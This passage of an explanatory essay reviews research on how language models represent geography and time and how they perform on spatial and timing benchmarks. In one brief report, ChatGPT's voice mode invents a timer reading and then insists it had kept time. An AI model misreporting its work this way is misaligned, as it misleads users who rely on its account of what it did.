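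A probe can produce an accurate-looking map from a model that doesn't contain one. Suppose the model only stores which country each place is in. The probe is trained on the true coordinates of many French places, so it can learn to output the middle of France whenever the activations indicate "French". The map's geometry would then come from the coordinates used to train the probe.

Gurnee and Tegmark raised this problem themselves and tested for it by removing one country at a time from the probe's training examples, then checking where the probe put that country's places. They measured error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing gives an error of about 0.5. For the 70-billion-parameter model, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. Leaving out a New York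 borough raised it from 0.26 to 0.43, close to guessing. For the deaths of historical figures, leaving out a century made almost no difference. The probe usually put a missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong coordinates, which they called "weak evidence" that the model had learned the layout itself.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reanalysed the same places and historical figures and was more sceptical. Averaging the fixed vectors of the words in each place name gave R² scores of 0.50 to 0.59, without any language model processing the name. Vectors for specific Wikipedia articles, which distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, reached 0.79. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model still did clearly better, at about 0.9. Its typical error on these places was about 760 km, compared with 2,450 km for the Wikipedia vectors.

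However, someone who knew only which country each place was in, and always guessed that country's average position, would score an R² of 0.96 or better, so an R² of 0.9 on a world map could reflect knowledge of countries and little else. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predictions and the true positions was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. The timeline was also coarse. For deaths spanning nearly 2,800 years, the typical error was 95 years, and the probe hardly ordered people within a century.

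Another of Barenholtz's results supports the idea of an internal map. When Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that a place's country could predict, and fitted a new probe to what was left, the within-country correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53. The model evidently has information about where places are within a country, and the original probe missed much of it, presumably because getting the country right reduces the total error far more. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, also found spatial patterns that a standard probe doesn't show. A linear formula could read many individual US states from Llama-2's activations, as well as latitude and longitude, and some of these additional patterns were clearer than the coordinates. The model seems to store both regions and positions.

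Barenholtz's hardest test left whole continents out of the data used to fit the probe. Every representation, including Llama-2's, then did worse than guessing the average position. This failure of the probe doesn't show that the model has no map. If activations vary in waves across the globe, as Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts, a straight-line formula fitted to part of a wave will be wrong on the rest of it, even if every place is in the right position on the wave. Comparing distances between places on the missing continent with distances between their activations would be a more convincing test, because it requires no extrapolation.

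### Does the model use its map?

A quantity can be readable from a system without affecting what the system does. A listener may be able to tell from a taxi driver's accent where the driver grew up, but the accent doesn't affect the driver's route. To show that a model uses its coordinates, researchers have to change them and see whether its answers change to match.

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for individual neurons whose weights resembled the directions their probes had found. They found "space neurons" and "time neurons", whose activity follows a place's location or a work's date. The activity of one time neuron in the 7-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Holding this neuron at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, film and book. Switching off one space neuron most damaged the model's predictions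 of climate categories. Switching off another most damaged its predictions of the word "Europe", as in a sentence about Mount Etna and the continent's tallest active volcanoes. The second neuron could indicate that something is in Europe rather than form part of a coordinate system.

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tested the coordinates more directly in two small language models, GPT-Neo and DeBERTa. They trained a probe to read a city's coordinates from a middle layer, then used it to adjust the activations so that the probe's reading moved towards or away from the city's true location. They then passed the adjusted activations through the remaining layers.

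For one test, they trained a separate classifier to name the city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. Moving the coordinates towards the city's true location made the classifier more accurate, moving them away made it less so, and random changes had no effect. When they moved Tokyo's coordinates towards Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, though not by enough to change the classifier's answer.

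The more important test used GPT-Neo's own prediction of the next word after "is located in the country of". Moving the coordinates towards the true location raised its accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while moving them away reduced it almost to zero. Chen and colleagues explain the difference by saying the model was already close to its best. That may be right, but they did not report testing random changes of the same size on this task. The collapse is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because large changes to a network's activations can ruin its output whether or not they affect anything spatial.

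Modell's 2026 experiment on dates largely avoids this problem. Modell asked Llama-2 for the release years of 1,400 songs, films and books while pushing its activations towards those of a chosen year. This made the model more likely to answer with a year close to the target. It still gave a sensible year in nearly all cases, so the intervention had changed the date without breaking the model. The effect depended on the target year and disappeared when Modell intervened in the later layers, presumably because the model had already used the information by then. There is now good evidence that a text-trained model uses its internal timeline to answer questions about dates. The evidence that it uses a map of coordinates is more limited and comes mostly from small models.

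### Games and grids

The board game Othello allows a cleaner test, because the correct internal state is known exactly. Players take turns placing discs, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs flips them to their own colour. Defenders of language models cite Othello-GPT, a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022. The researchers read the board from the network's activations. They also edited the activations to change a disc, and its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

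Garg's check shows that it matters how researchers describe the board. A method that records who placed each disc and never flips any gets 80% of squares right. A linear probe for black, white or empty squares got only 74%, so it was no evidence that the network tracked flips. But Neel Nanda and colleagues had found in 2023 that the network represents discs as "mine" or "theirs", relative to the player about to move. A linear probe for that description was 99% accurate, compared with 81% for the method that never flips discs, which shows that Othello-GPT does keep track of the board.

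Spiegel's objection still applies because ordinary writing rarely determines a physical scene so completely. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) moves closer to ordinary language by probing for object positions and spatial relations such as "above" and "below".

In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2021), Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether a model can connect its spatial words to a new space. They gave GPT-3 small text grids, each with one position marked and labelled with a word such as "left", then asked it to label new grids, including positions whose words had not appeared in the examples. They did the same with colours, written as amounts of red, green and blue. The largest model did much better than chance. It could also handle a rotation of the whole grid, which changed the meaning of every direction word consistently,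 but it did badly when they assigned the words at random.

GPT-3 is now an old model, but the result is useful because a model can't learn from text alone which side is left. The model can still learn from text how left, right, up and down are related, and once a few examples show what some of the words mean, it can infer others from those relations.

### Lost in Manhattan

A model that gives good directions doesn't necessarily have an accurate internal map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, generated turn-by-turn routes between them, and trained networks from scratch to predict the next turn. These networks had the design of GPT-2, an early language model, but weren't trained on ordinary writing.

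The networks planned routes between intersections well, but when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' turns, it looked little like Manhattan. The networks also did badly when a detour forced them off their planned route. Vafa said that closing 1% of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. A driver with an accurate map would go around the block. This was strong evidence that a model can predict almost perfectly in familiar conditions and still lack information it needs when something changes.

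*World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026) accepts that the failure occurs but disputes the explanation. A map reconstructed from a network's outputs can look wrong either because the network's internal map is wrong or because the network misjudges its position on a correct map. The study looked inside a network trained in this way and found that it accurately represented the intersections and the streets between them. Changing these representations changed how the network navigated, so it was using the map. Its errors therefore seem to come from the processes that track its position and choose the next turn.

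This distinction matters even more for language models. Llama-2's map is allocentric, so it locates Cairo and Oslo but not the model itself. The taxi network at least has a current intersection, which it has to update after every turn. Llama-2's timeline has the same gap, because dating a song to 1975 doesn't establish today's date.

These findings are evidence that text-trained models internally represent space and time, at least for the positions of well-known places and the dates of well-known works. They don't show that such a model can track its own position or elapsed time, because the probes recover fixed facts, such as where Cairo is and when a song came out.

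## How well do current models reason about space?

Spatial reasoning means using a description or picture of a layout to work out something it doesn't state, such as what is behind a person who has just turned round. This is different from knowing geographic facts, such as where Cairo is. Researchers test spatial reasoning with a few kinds of task, many of them borrowed from psychology. Mental rotation means judging whether one object would match another if rotated. Perspective-taking means working out where things are from a viewpoint other than one's own. Navigation means finding a route and keeping track of one's position along it, and assembly means working out how parts fit together, as with flat-pack furniture.

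*SpatialText* (Jiang, Qin and Li, 2026) describes a perspective-taking problem that models often get wrong. A person is lying on their back with their head towards the north, and the task is to work out which direction is on their left. Models tend to answer west, but the correct answer is east. If the person sat up, they would face south, towards their feet, with east on their left. West would be correct if the person were lying face down, or standing and facing north.

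Someone facing south has east on their left. "West" is a tempting answer because "left" and "west" go together so often in writing, as they do on a map with north at the top. A simple rule gives the right answer without any imagining. Each direction is a pair of numbers, the first for east and the second for north, so north is (0, 1) and south is (0, −1). If someone faces (a, b), their left is (−b, a). For south, that gives (1, 0), which is east. Nobody can tell from a correct answer alone whether a person or model pictured the bed or followed the rule.

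### The starting point in 2024 and 2025

In 2024, Santhosh Ramakrishnan and colleagues released SPACE, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) based on research into how people and animals deal with space. Many of its tasks had both text and image versions, so the researchers could test text-only and multimodal models on much the same problems. The leading models of the time scored close to chance on several classic tests of animal cognition.

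GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, did much better than earlier models on eight benchmarks that used images. It matched people at estimating measurements and judging how objects are placed relative to one another. It was still well behind people at perspective-taking, reconstructing a three-dimensional object from partial views, and solving problems about folding or assembling objects.

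### Rooms described in words

Questions that contain only text come closest to testing the critics' argument, but the test is imperfect because most leading models were also trained on images. Scores from text-only models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 are therefore the most useful.

SpatialText includes 485 questions about descriptions that people wrote from photographs of real rooms. The descriptions use egocentric terms (such as "to the left of the bed"), allocentric terms (such as compass directions) or both. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models. Guessing would score about 25%.

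| Model | Released | Egocentric (46 questions) | Allocentric (231) | Hybrid (208) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 | 58.7 | 88.7 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 56.5 | 80.1 | 59.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2024 | 39.1 | 66.2 | 55.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 2023 | 32.6 | 37.2 | 26.0 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that current models rely heavily on which words usually occur together, and don't build a coherent internal picture of the room. That may be right about the small models, which made up most of their sample, but it doesn't fit DeepSeek-V3.2 well. DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly answered 86% of the questions that required a change of viewpoint, better than its overall score of 81%. None of the 46 egocentric questions required such a change, so the 86% covers only the other two styles of description.

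Its trouble with egocentric descriptions came almost entirely from questions about where one object is relative to another. It answered 12 of 28 correctly (43%), compared with 89% when the descriptions used fixed directions. One possible reason is that "left of the bed" can mean the left as seen by someone standing at the foot of the bed or the left of someone lying in it. Jiang and colleagues give no human scores, so we can't tell whether people would have agreed on the answers.

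Snorkel AI's *SnorkelSpatial* avoids this ambiguity. The model reads a description of a square board with particles on it, then a list of 10 to 200 moves and turns. It must work out where something is or which way it faces, either on a fixed map or relative to something else. In a shortened example, a particle facing south takes a step backwards, and then the board turns 180 degrees. The step doesn't change the particle's direction, but the board's turn does, so the particle ends up facing north.

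GPT-5 got 74% of these problems right, and GPT-5.4, from early 2026, got 99%. GPT-5.4 made only about three mistakes in 330 problems, which rules out a general inability to reason egocentrically. But the two tests used different models and very different language, so GPT-5.4 might still misjudge what somebody means by "left of the bed".

GPT-5.4 also trained on images, so its 99% doesn't show what a model can learn from text alone. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a text-only model from August 2025, scored 53%. That was far behind GPT-5, but ahead of two multimodal models from the same year, Claude Opus 4.1 (45%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (15%). As with the ratings of words, training on images didn't guarantee a better score.

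The worst text-only results come from *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which introduces MentalMap, a benchmark built from 100 simulated houses and translated into eight languages. Its questions range from recalling a stated fact to imagining a different viewpoint and updating the scene after something moves. The researchers tested 13 models, one of which was too weak for a useful comparison. The other 12 all scored less than half as high on viewpoint questions as on recall, in every language where their recall was good enough to compare. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, scored about 89% on recall and about 25% on viewpoint questions.

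Pan and colleagues then gave a sample of the questions to at least three native speakers of each language, who had to answer from the text alone, without taking notes. They scored 0% on viewpoint in all eight languages, and about 41% on updating the scene. The researchers attribute these scores to limited working memory. Impatience may also partly explain the zero, because people could skip questions and skips counted as wrong. Whatever the reason, the viewpoint questions can't show that models lack an ability people have, since people got none of them right.

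Telling the models to reason step by step instead of answering directly also changed their scores. It raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on the English viewpoint questions from 10% to 43%, but lowered the score of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by 16 points. Pan and colleagues left models with built-in long reasoning for later work, so MentalMap doesn't yet show how the strongest systems would do.

### The same maze in different formats

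If a model builds a map from what it reads, the format of the text shouldn't matter much. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with mazes written either as lists of connections, such as "(0,0) connects to (0,1)", or as grids of characters, with a hash sign for each wall and a dot for each open square. When told to reason step by step, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, solved 86% of the smallest mazes from lists but only 34% from grids.

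Li and colleagues conclude that the models they tested don't have robust spatial world models. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with the list than with the grid, which supports their conclusion because most people would find the grid far easier. A model reads the grid as one long line of tokens, in which a square and the square below it are a whole row apart. The list puts every pair of connected squares side by side, so Gemini probably did better with it because it required less spatial reasoning.

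Another of their findings is less convincing. They asked models four questions about the same maze, the last identical to the first, and found that the models worked out the answer again instead of reusing it. That is inefficient, but it doesn't show that a model has no map. The models were also small or cheap. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, solved almost none of the smallest mazes when asked for a path straight away, but solved 78% of them when told to reason first.

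By April 2026, leading models could handle grids much better. *From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested models on 100 pictures of mazes. Without running code or using other tools, they had to give the exact shortest path or correctly say that there was none. GPT-5.5 solved 96 of the mazes, while Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31. Opus 4.7 solved 90 when given the same mazes as text grids, so its main weakness was in reading the pictures. An earlier version, Opus 4.6, copied an 8×8 maze as a 10×10 grid with misplaced walls, then searched that grid for a path.

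The written reasoning that Rodríguez Salgado could see followed the same pattern. The model turned the picture into rows of symbols, then tried one path after another, backing up whenever it hit a wall. With its reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 solved only 15 mazes. When Rodríguez Salgado told models to trace the path by eye instead of writing out a grid or searching step by step, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still wrote out a grid. GPT-5.5 solved four of ten much larger mazes and ran out of tokens on two of the others.

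### Comparing models with people on pictures

*Show, Don't Tell* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, July 2026) reports results on SpatialGen-Bench, a set of 470 image-based problems of 14 kinds. People scored 87.8% overall, and the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 61.0%. The gap was widest on perspective-taking, where people scored 51 points higher than the best model.

Some models answered visually, for instance by drawing a route on the picture, instead of using words. The best of these, GPT Image 2, scored only 54.5% overall, but it solved 71 of the 192 problems that GPT-5.4 got wrong. Having to put the answer into words or coordinates may make some spatial problems harder for a model, but the two systems differ in many other ways that could also explain this result.

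An even larger gap appeared on a task from a children's intelligence test. *Spatial-IQ* (Rim, Long and colleagues, 2026) showed people and models computer-generated stacks of identical objects and asked how many objects were in each stack, including hidden ones that must be there to hold up the visible ones. People got 82.1% right. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 17.7%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro (14.8%), Claude Opus 4.6 (14.1%) and, lower down, GPT-5.4 (8.3%). On stacks of 26 or more objects, people got 69% right and the models together got about 1%.

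Poor visual perception explains only part of this. When Rim and colleagues gave each object its own colour, three of the models improved from about 15% to between 21% and 24%. When they instead supplied the correct intermediate counts, three models improved from 14–18% to around 80%. The models could evidently combine the counts but couldn't work them out from the picture.

Training closed much of the gap. An older model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, improved from 2.9% to 62.6% after the researchers trained it to break the problem into steps and then rewarded correct totals. The same software generated the training and test stacks, so the skill might not carry over to real boxes in a warehouse. Still, the improvement shows that the model's low initial score was not a fixed limit of its design.

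Spatial-IQ also has a rotation task, in which a person or model sees a stack from two sides and identifies which objects are visible in one view but not the other. People got only about 46% of these right, so the task is a poor measure of how models differ from people.

People do better than GPT-5.2 on an easier rotation test. The test shows a shape made of cubes and three others, and asks which of the three can't be a rotated copy of the first. People score about 79%, and guessing would score 33%. Hayashi and Hirata (2026) found in *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 50%.

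They then gave GPT-5.2 a program that turned the shapes on command and returned pictures of the result. Over ten runs, it scored between 50% and 62.5%. It viewed the shapes from several sides and described them in words, but never turned one shape until it matched another. When the researchers added a reset command that put all the shapes in the same position, its score rose to as much as 97.5%. GPT-5.2 could see the difference between two shapes once they were lined up, but it couldn't use rotation to line them up itself. Of all the failures on pictures, this looks most like a missing spatial skill, because the model could see each rotation instead of having to imagine it.

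These results from pictures are weak evidence about how well models reason about space in text. Opus 4.7 scores much higher on text grids, which suggests that when it misreads a picture of a maze, the cause is often the way it processes images.

### Games and floor plans in late 2026

GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, was a big improvement. The clearest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out what the controls do and what the goal is, then plan their moves. People can solve all of the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports results for two harnesses. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. The table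 shows Astra's scores, in per cent, at each level of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Memory made far more difference than effort. With the second harness, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest effort setting, while with the standard harness it never scored above 62.7%. Astra must have been able to work out nearly all the games. Much of its trouble with the standard harness was in remembering what it had worked out, so the scores reflect the harness as well as the model.

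With the second harness and maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The human figures came from ARC Prize's earlier tests of about 500 members of the public. Because the games were designed to be unfamiliar, this result is relevant to LeCun's argument that intelligence is the ability to learn new tasks quickly. ARC Prize adds that the games are tightly limited and completely predictable, and it doesn't consider Astra to be AGI.

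To keep track of a game, Astra wrote notes in a compact shorthand it had invented, covering the positions of objects, the rules it had discovered and the moves it planned. One note reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn number, the player's position, what the player is carrying and the direction it faces. When ARC Prize also let it run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs to predict where the guards would go and to check those predictions against what happened.

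Models improved just as quickly on Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, in which they draw an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photographs of its interior. Two models from April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, scored 0.245 and 0.362 on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.497 in the autumn, and in October Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, the same as people.

That tie is less exact than it looks, because people did only 12 of the 50 apartments. The scoring depends mostly on which rooms connect to which. It ignores rotation and reflection, so a plan with every room on the wrong side of the corridor would score as well as the correct one. The result is good evidence that Gemini 4 Carbon can combine many views into one layout, but it doesn't show whether the model can tell left from right or judge distances.

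Results on furniture are older and worse. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) describes an informal test from a staff retreat. Staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then gave models the manual and asked in which step each part first appears. The best models scored around 40%. Epoch AI had no proper human score for comparison, but its light experiments suggested people could do the task in well under half an hour.

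A larger test, Flat-Pack Bench, has multiple-choice questions about which parts connect and what comes next in videos of people assembling IKEA furniture. People got more than 94% right, while the best of about two dozen systems tested, GPT-5 among them, got around 41%, according to a radio station's summary (101.5 The Fox, *AI Is Worse Than Humans At Putting Furniture Together*). No comparable scores are available for Astra or Gemini 4 Carbon, so it is unclear how much of this gap remains.

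Three-dimensional games give mixed evidence about Astra's spatial reasoning. An enthusiast known as CozyBlaze had it play Portal, a puzzle game in which the player moves around by opening linked holes in walls and floors. According to 0dev's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Autonomously Beats 3D Puzzle Game Portal*, the run took 24 hours and 3,336 tool calls. It used a tool for pausing the game, so Astra didn't always have to keep up with events. Portal also came out in 2007 and has many written walkthroughs online, so Astra may already have known about the game's world, which Notebookcheck called unfamiliar.

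In MazeBench, a 3D puzzle world unrelated to Rodríguez Salgado's maze pictures of the same name, Astra found only 14 of 100 gems. A player has to recognise places from changing views, control a character and remember where it has been, and failing at any of these would lower the score. Still, the low score shows that near-perfect results on ARC-AGI-3 don't carry over to every kind of space.

### Does solving a problem in symbols count?

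Many of these successes came from turning a spatial problem into symbols and reasoning about the symbols. Rodríguez Salgado argues that this isn't human-like spatial understanding, because people see the way through a maze in seconds, while a model searches in words for thousands of tokens and fails when it runs out of them.

The contrast with people is weaker than it sounds, partly because Rodríguez Salgado didn't time any people, and partly because people also do some spatial tasks step by step. In the classic experiments that Hayashi and Hirata cite, people took longer to compare two objects the further they had to rotate one of them in their minds. Psychologists have also found that people take longer to follow a winding line by eye when the line is longer. So a system that needs more steps for a bigger problem may still be thinking spatially.

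People also use symbols to reason about space. A ship's navigator below deck can work out the ship's position from its heading, speed and time travelled, using a pencil and a table of figures, and we would still say the navigator knows where the ship is. Astra is also tracking position in the ordinary sense when it writes down that a player is at (24,20) facing west.

It is fairer to judge models by whether their methods still work in new layouts or unexpected situations than by how closely they resemble people. The networks trained on New York taxi routes failed this test when a few streets were closed. Astra passed it in ARC-AGI-3, where it had to work out each game's rules and corrected its predictions when they were wrong. If understanding a space means having a usable model of its structure, Astra together with its harness understood those games, whether or not it experienced them as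 spaces.

Working in symbols has drawbacks. Someone or something must first turn the world into symbols, and many models still fail at this, as they did with the maze pictures and the stacked objects. It is also slow: GPT-5.5 took an average of 29 seconds per maze, which is fast enough to plan a route but too slow to catch a falling glass. These drawbacks matter most if the definition of AGI includes physical work, and robot tests measure them better than puzzles do.

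A line of shorthand in Astra's notes held enough spatial information for Astra to play most levels more efficiently than a typical person. This is some evidence against Fei-Fei Li's argument that a one-dimensional string of language is too poor a medium for space. But Astra had already learned from images as well as text, and text might be able to express a layout yet still be a poor way to learn about layouts. Text-only models can learn a fair amount of spatial reasoning from writing, as gpt-oss-120b's 53% on SnorkelSpatial and DeepSeek-V3.2's 81% on SpatialText show. Both models date from 2025, and finding out how much further text could go would require training a model of Astra's size without any images.

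## Can models tell how much time has passed?

Astra's notes on its games began with a turn number. Nothing happens between turns in a turn-based game, so a player can keep track of time by the turn number alone. In most work, trains leave and deadlines pass whether or not anyone has acted.

A model needs different information for different questions about time. It needs only the dates in a biography to work out how old someone was in 1975. It needs a fact from outside the text to know today's date. To tell whether a job has taken ten seconds or ten minutes, it needs fresh information while it works.

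### Dates in a text and today's date

Good models handle dates and durations well when the text supplies them. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* showed text-only models two conversations, each with a log of times, and asked which reply had taken longer to generate. The reasoning model QwQ-32B got 99% right, even when the logs were altered so that the longer reply took less time. Two smaller models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, scored 27% and 48% on the altered logs because they often went by the length of the text.

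None of this gives a model the current date. Its training text ends at a cutoff date, and people may use the model for a year or more afterwards. *Static Models, Dynamic World* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) surveys the resulting errors, including outdated facts and invented future events.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, found two separate answers to the question of what year a model "thinks" it is. One is implicit in its grammar. After "In 1960 there", a model predicts "was", and after a year far enough ahead it predicts "will" or "is". The year at which the past tense stops being the more probable choice is the model's implied present. Across 13 models that had only been through pre-training, this year was off from the training cutoff by about ten months on average.

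When asked the current year, two small OLMo2 models initially gave answers that averaged between 2011 and 2016, with little confidence in any of them, although some of their training text came from 2023. After further training on example conversations, their answer was always 2023.

Stating the year in a prompt usually changes the year a model gives, but rarely the year implied by its choice of tense. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this with 351 years, and it changed the stated year for 94.6% of them but the implied year only 1.7% of the time. A model from 2023 that has just read that it is 2035 may give the year as 2035 and still assign "will be" a higher probability than "was" after "In 2030 there". People make a milder version of this mistake when they write last year's date in January. The models in the study were small, and larger ones may be more consistent. For most purposes, though,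 a date in the prompt is enough, and a chatbot's software can add it.

### Why the order of tokens doesn't give seconds

Elapsed time is a harder problem because of the input a language model receives. The network's main operation, attention, compares tokens with one another, and it needs their order to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Position encoding supplies that order. One common method rotates each token's vector by an angle proportional to its place in the sequence, so comparing a token at position *m* with one at position *n* gives a result that depends on the tokens and the difference *m* − *n*.

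That difference is a number of tokens, with no record of how long they took. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* expresses the missing step as a formula:

elapsed time = number of tokens × seconds per token.

Garikaparthi gives an example in which a model writes 200 tokens of code. On a data-centre chip this might take 4 seconds, or 0.02 seconds per token. An online service with network delays might take 8 seconds, and a home computer running a compressed version of the model might take 20. The model could in principle count the tokens, but the seconds per token depend on the equipment, which can change after training and doesn't appear in the prompt.

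The time users take is even less predictable. A user may spend five minutes writing one sentence and then paste in ten pages in a second.

However well a model reasons, it can't work out how much time has passed unless the text contains some clue. A model that also takes photographs as input has the same problem.

### Guessing without a clock

In the spring of 2026, a video showed ChatGPT's voice mode making up a time when a user asked it to act as a timer, then insisting that it had kept track. Gizmodo reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "a known issue" and thought a fix might take another year. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that the voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than OpenAI's best. OpenAI replaced it in July, as Willison noted in *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). The clip is poor evidence about leading models, but any model without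 a clock would have had to guess.

Garikaparthi asked four models to estimate how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as writing a short program or summarising a text, and then timed them. Most tasks took between 1 and 90 seconds. GPT-5 and GPT-4o typically overestimated, at 6.1 and 3.6 times the real duration. Two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, typically underestimated, at 0.55 and 0.78 times the real duration. GPT-5's estimates tended to rise with the real durations (a correlation of 0.55), while those of the small models showed no reliable relationship to them.

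The models did no better when they estimated the time after finishing. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for replies that had taken 8 seconds. In longer jobs with tools, it estimated 30 seconds for ten minutes of work.

Models asked which of two tasks would take them longer, without having to estimate seconds, were almost always right on pairs chosen at random. Garikaparthi considered these too easy and put together 26 harder pairs, on which the models scored between 46% and 58%, about what guessing would give. In eleven of the harder pairs, the task labelled as more difficult took less time. For example, writing a certain kind of memory cache was labelled hard but took 9.4 seconds, while a medium logic puzzle took 10.1. GPT-5 got two of these eleven right, or 18%.

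Garikaparthi takes the 18% as a sign that GPT-5 judges duration by difficulty. That is plausible, but eleven pairs are very few, and the other three models scored about 50% on them. If all four had been guessing, the chance of at least one score this low would still have been about one in eight. Some of the other pairs were nearly impossible to rank, such as two tasks that took 5.63 and 5.69 seconds. The near-perfect scores on random pairs deserve more attention than the paper gives them, because they show that models know roughly which jobs are longer, even though they get the scale wrong.

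*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* reports more favourable results. Its main hypothesis is that models treat tokens as units of time. Without timestamps, six open models picked the reply that had taken longer to generate in 67% to 92% of cases. When users wrote that they were in a hurry, the models shortened their answers by 5% to 11% on average, with little or no loss of accuracy. In a game called BombRush, a model searched a grid for a bomb while its reasoning ran down a countdown, for example by 5 seconds per 500 tokens. Two of the four models tested wrote less at each step as time ran out.

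The models could give all of these sensible responses without sensing time passing. In the comparison of replies, the model was told that one model had written both at a constant speed, so the longer one must have taken longer. A model can learn from text that "be quick" often means "be brief". BombRush displayed the remaining seconds at every move. The experiments show that text-only models can reason about how long text takes to produce and can act on a time limit they are shown.

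### Negotiating against the clock

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) tested whether models act on a deadline without being reminded of it. Two copies of a model played a hiring manager and a job candidate who had to agree on salary, holidays and other terms within four, five or six minutes. Each message used up the time it would take to say aloud at 150 words a minute.

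The version of GPT-5.1 used in ChatGPT closed 12 of 300 deals (4%) when the agents learned the time limit only at the start. It closed 97 of 300 (32%) when each message also included the number of seconds left. With a limit on the number of messages instead of a time limit, it closed between 98% and 100% of deals.

The agents evidently knew how to bargain. They also had enough turns, since they exchanged nearly seven messages on average before time ran out, and they still reached a deal 98% of the time when limited to six messages. Their offers were about as good with the countdown as without it, but they accepted offers far more often with it.

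The agents could have worked out roughly how much time was left by simple multiplication, because both had the speaking rate. A typical message of 93 words takes 37 seconds at that rate, so a four-minute limit leaves room for about six. When Sehgal and colleagues told the same model to estimate the remaining time before each move, it closed 36% of deals, compared with 24% with the countdown in the same batch of tests. Repeatedly telling it to act with urgency, without giving any numbers, also worked better than the countdown. This model's main problem seems to have been that it didn't take time into account unless prompted.

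Other models behaved differently. Instructions to track time helped GPT-4.1 less than the countdown did, and didn't help GPT-5-mini at all. The standard version of GPT-5.1 closed under 3% of deals even with updates, and only five of the ten model configurations improved by a statistically significant amount. Sehgal and colleagues didn't test people, so we don't know how many deals two humans without a watch would have closed.

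A model can also miss a deadline because it is slow, even if its sense of time is good. GPT-5 wrote about 1,800 tokens of reasoning before each message and sent only two or three messages per negotiation. *CoworkerBench* (2026) cites a similar case from Gaia2, a test in which the simulated world keeps changing while the model generates text. Removing the delay raised one model's score on time-sensitive tasks from zero to 34.4%.

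### Noticing that information is out of date

An agent that looked up a share price an hour ago should check it again before answering a question about it, but it has no reason to recheck the radius of the Earth. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of such decisions called TicToc. It contains 1,864 conversations in 76 settings, each with three versions that differ in how long the user waited before the last question. At least five people judged whether the agent should use a tool again or answer from what it already had, and the researchers kept only the cases on which people clearly agreed.

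Choosing at random would match people's judgment 50% of the time. Without timestamps, the models had no way of knowing how long the user had been away, so even the best of the 18 matched it just over 55% of the time. Even with a timestamp on every message, no model got above 65%. Most of them used tools more often, including when people thought it unnecessary. Giving the models the length of the gap directly, so that they didn't have to subtract one time from another, made little difference.

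Part of the explanation is that one family of models, Qwen3, included a timestamp in fewer than 4% of the reasoning texts it wrote before answering. A general reminder to be aware of the time hardly helped, though detailed rules with examples helped two of OpenAI's reasoning models. Training worked much better. When Cheng and colleagues trained several small open models on people's choices, all the models improved greatly in settings they hadn't seen.

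*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reports that models can check the date and still fail to act on it. In one scenario, a user books a medical check-up for 6 May, and the agent's notes include advice to fast beforehand and rest early. On 5 June the user returns to the same conversation and asks how to plan the evening. The five models in the study reliably called the clock available to them. Some wrote in their reasoning that the appointment had passed, but still told the user to prepare for it.

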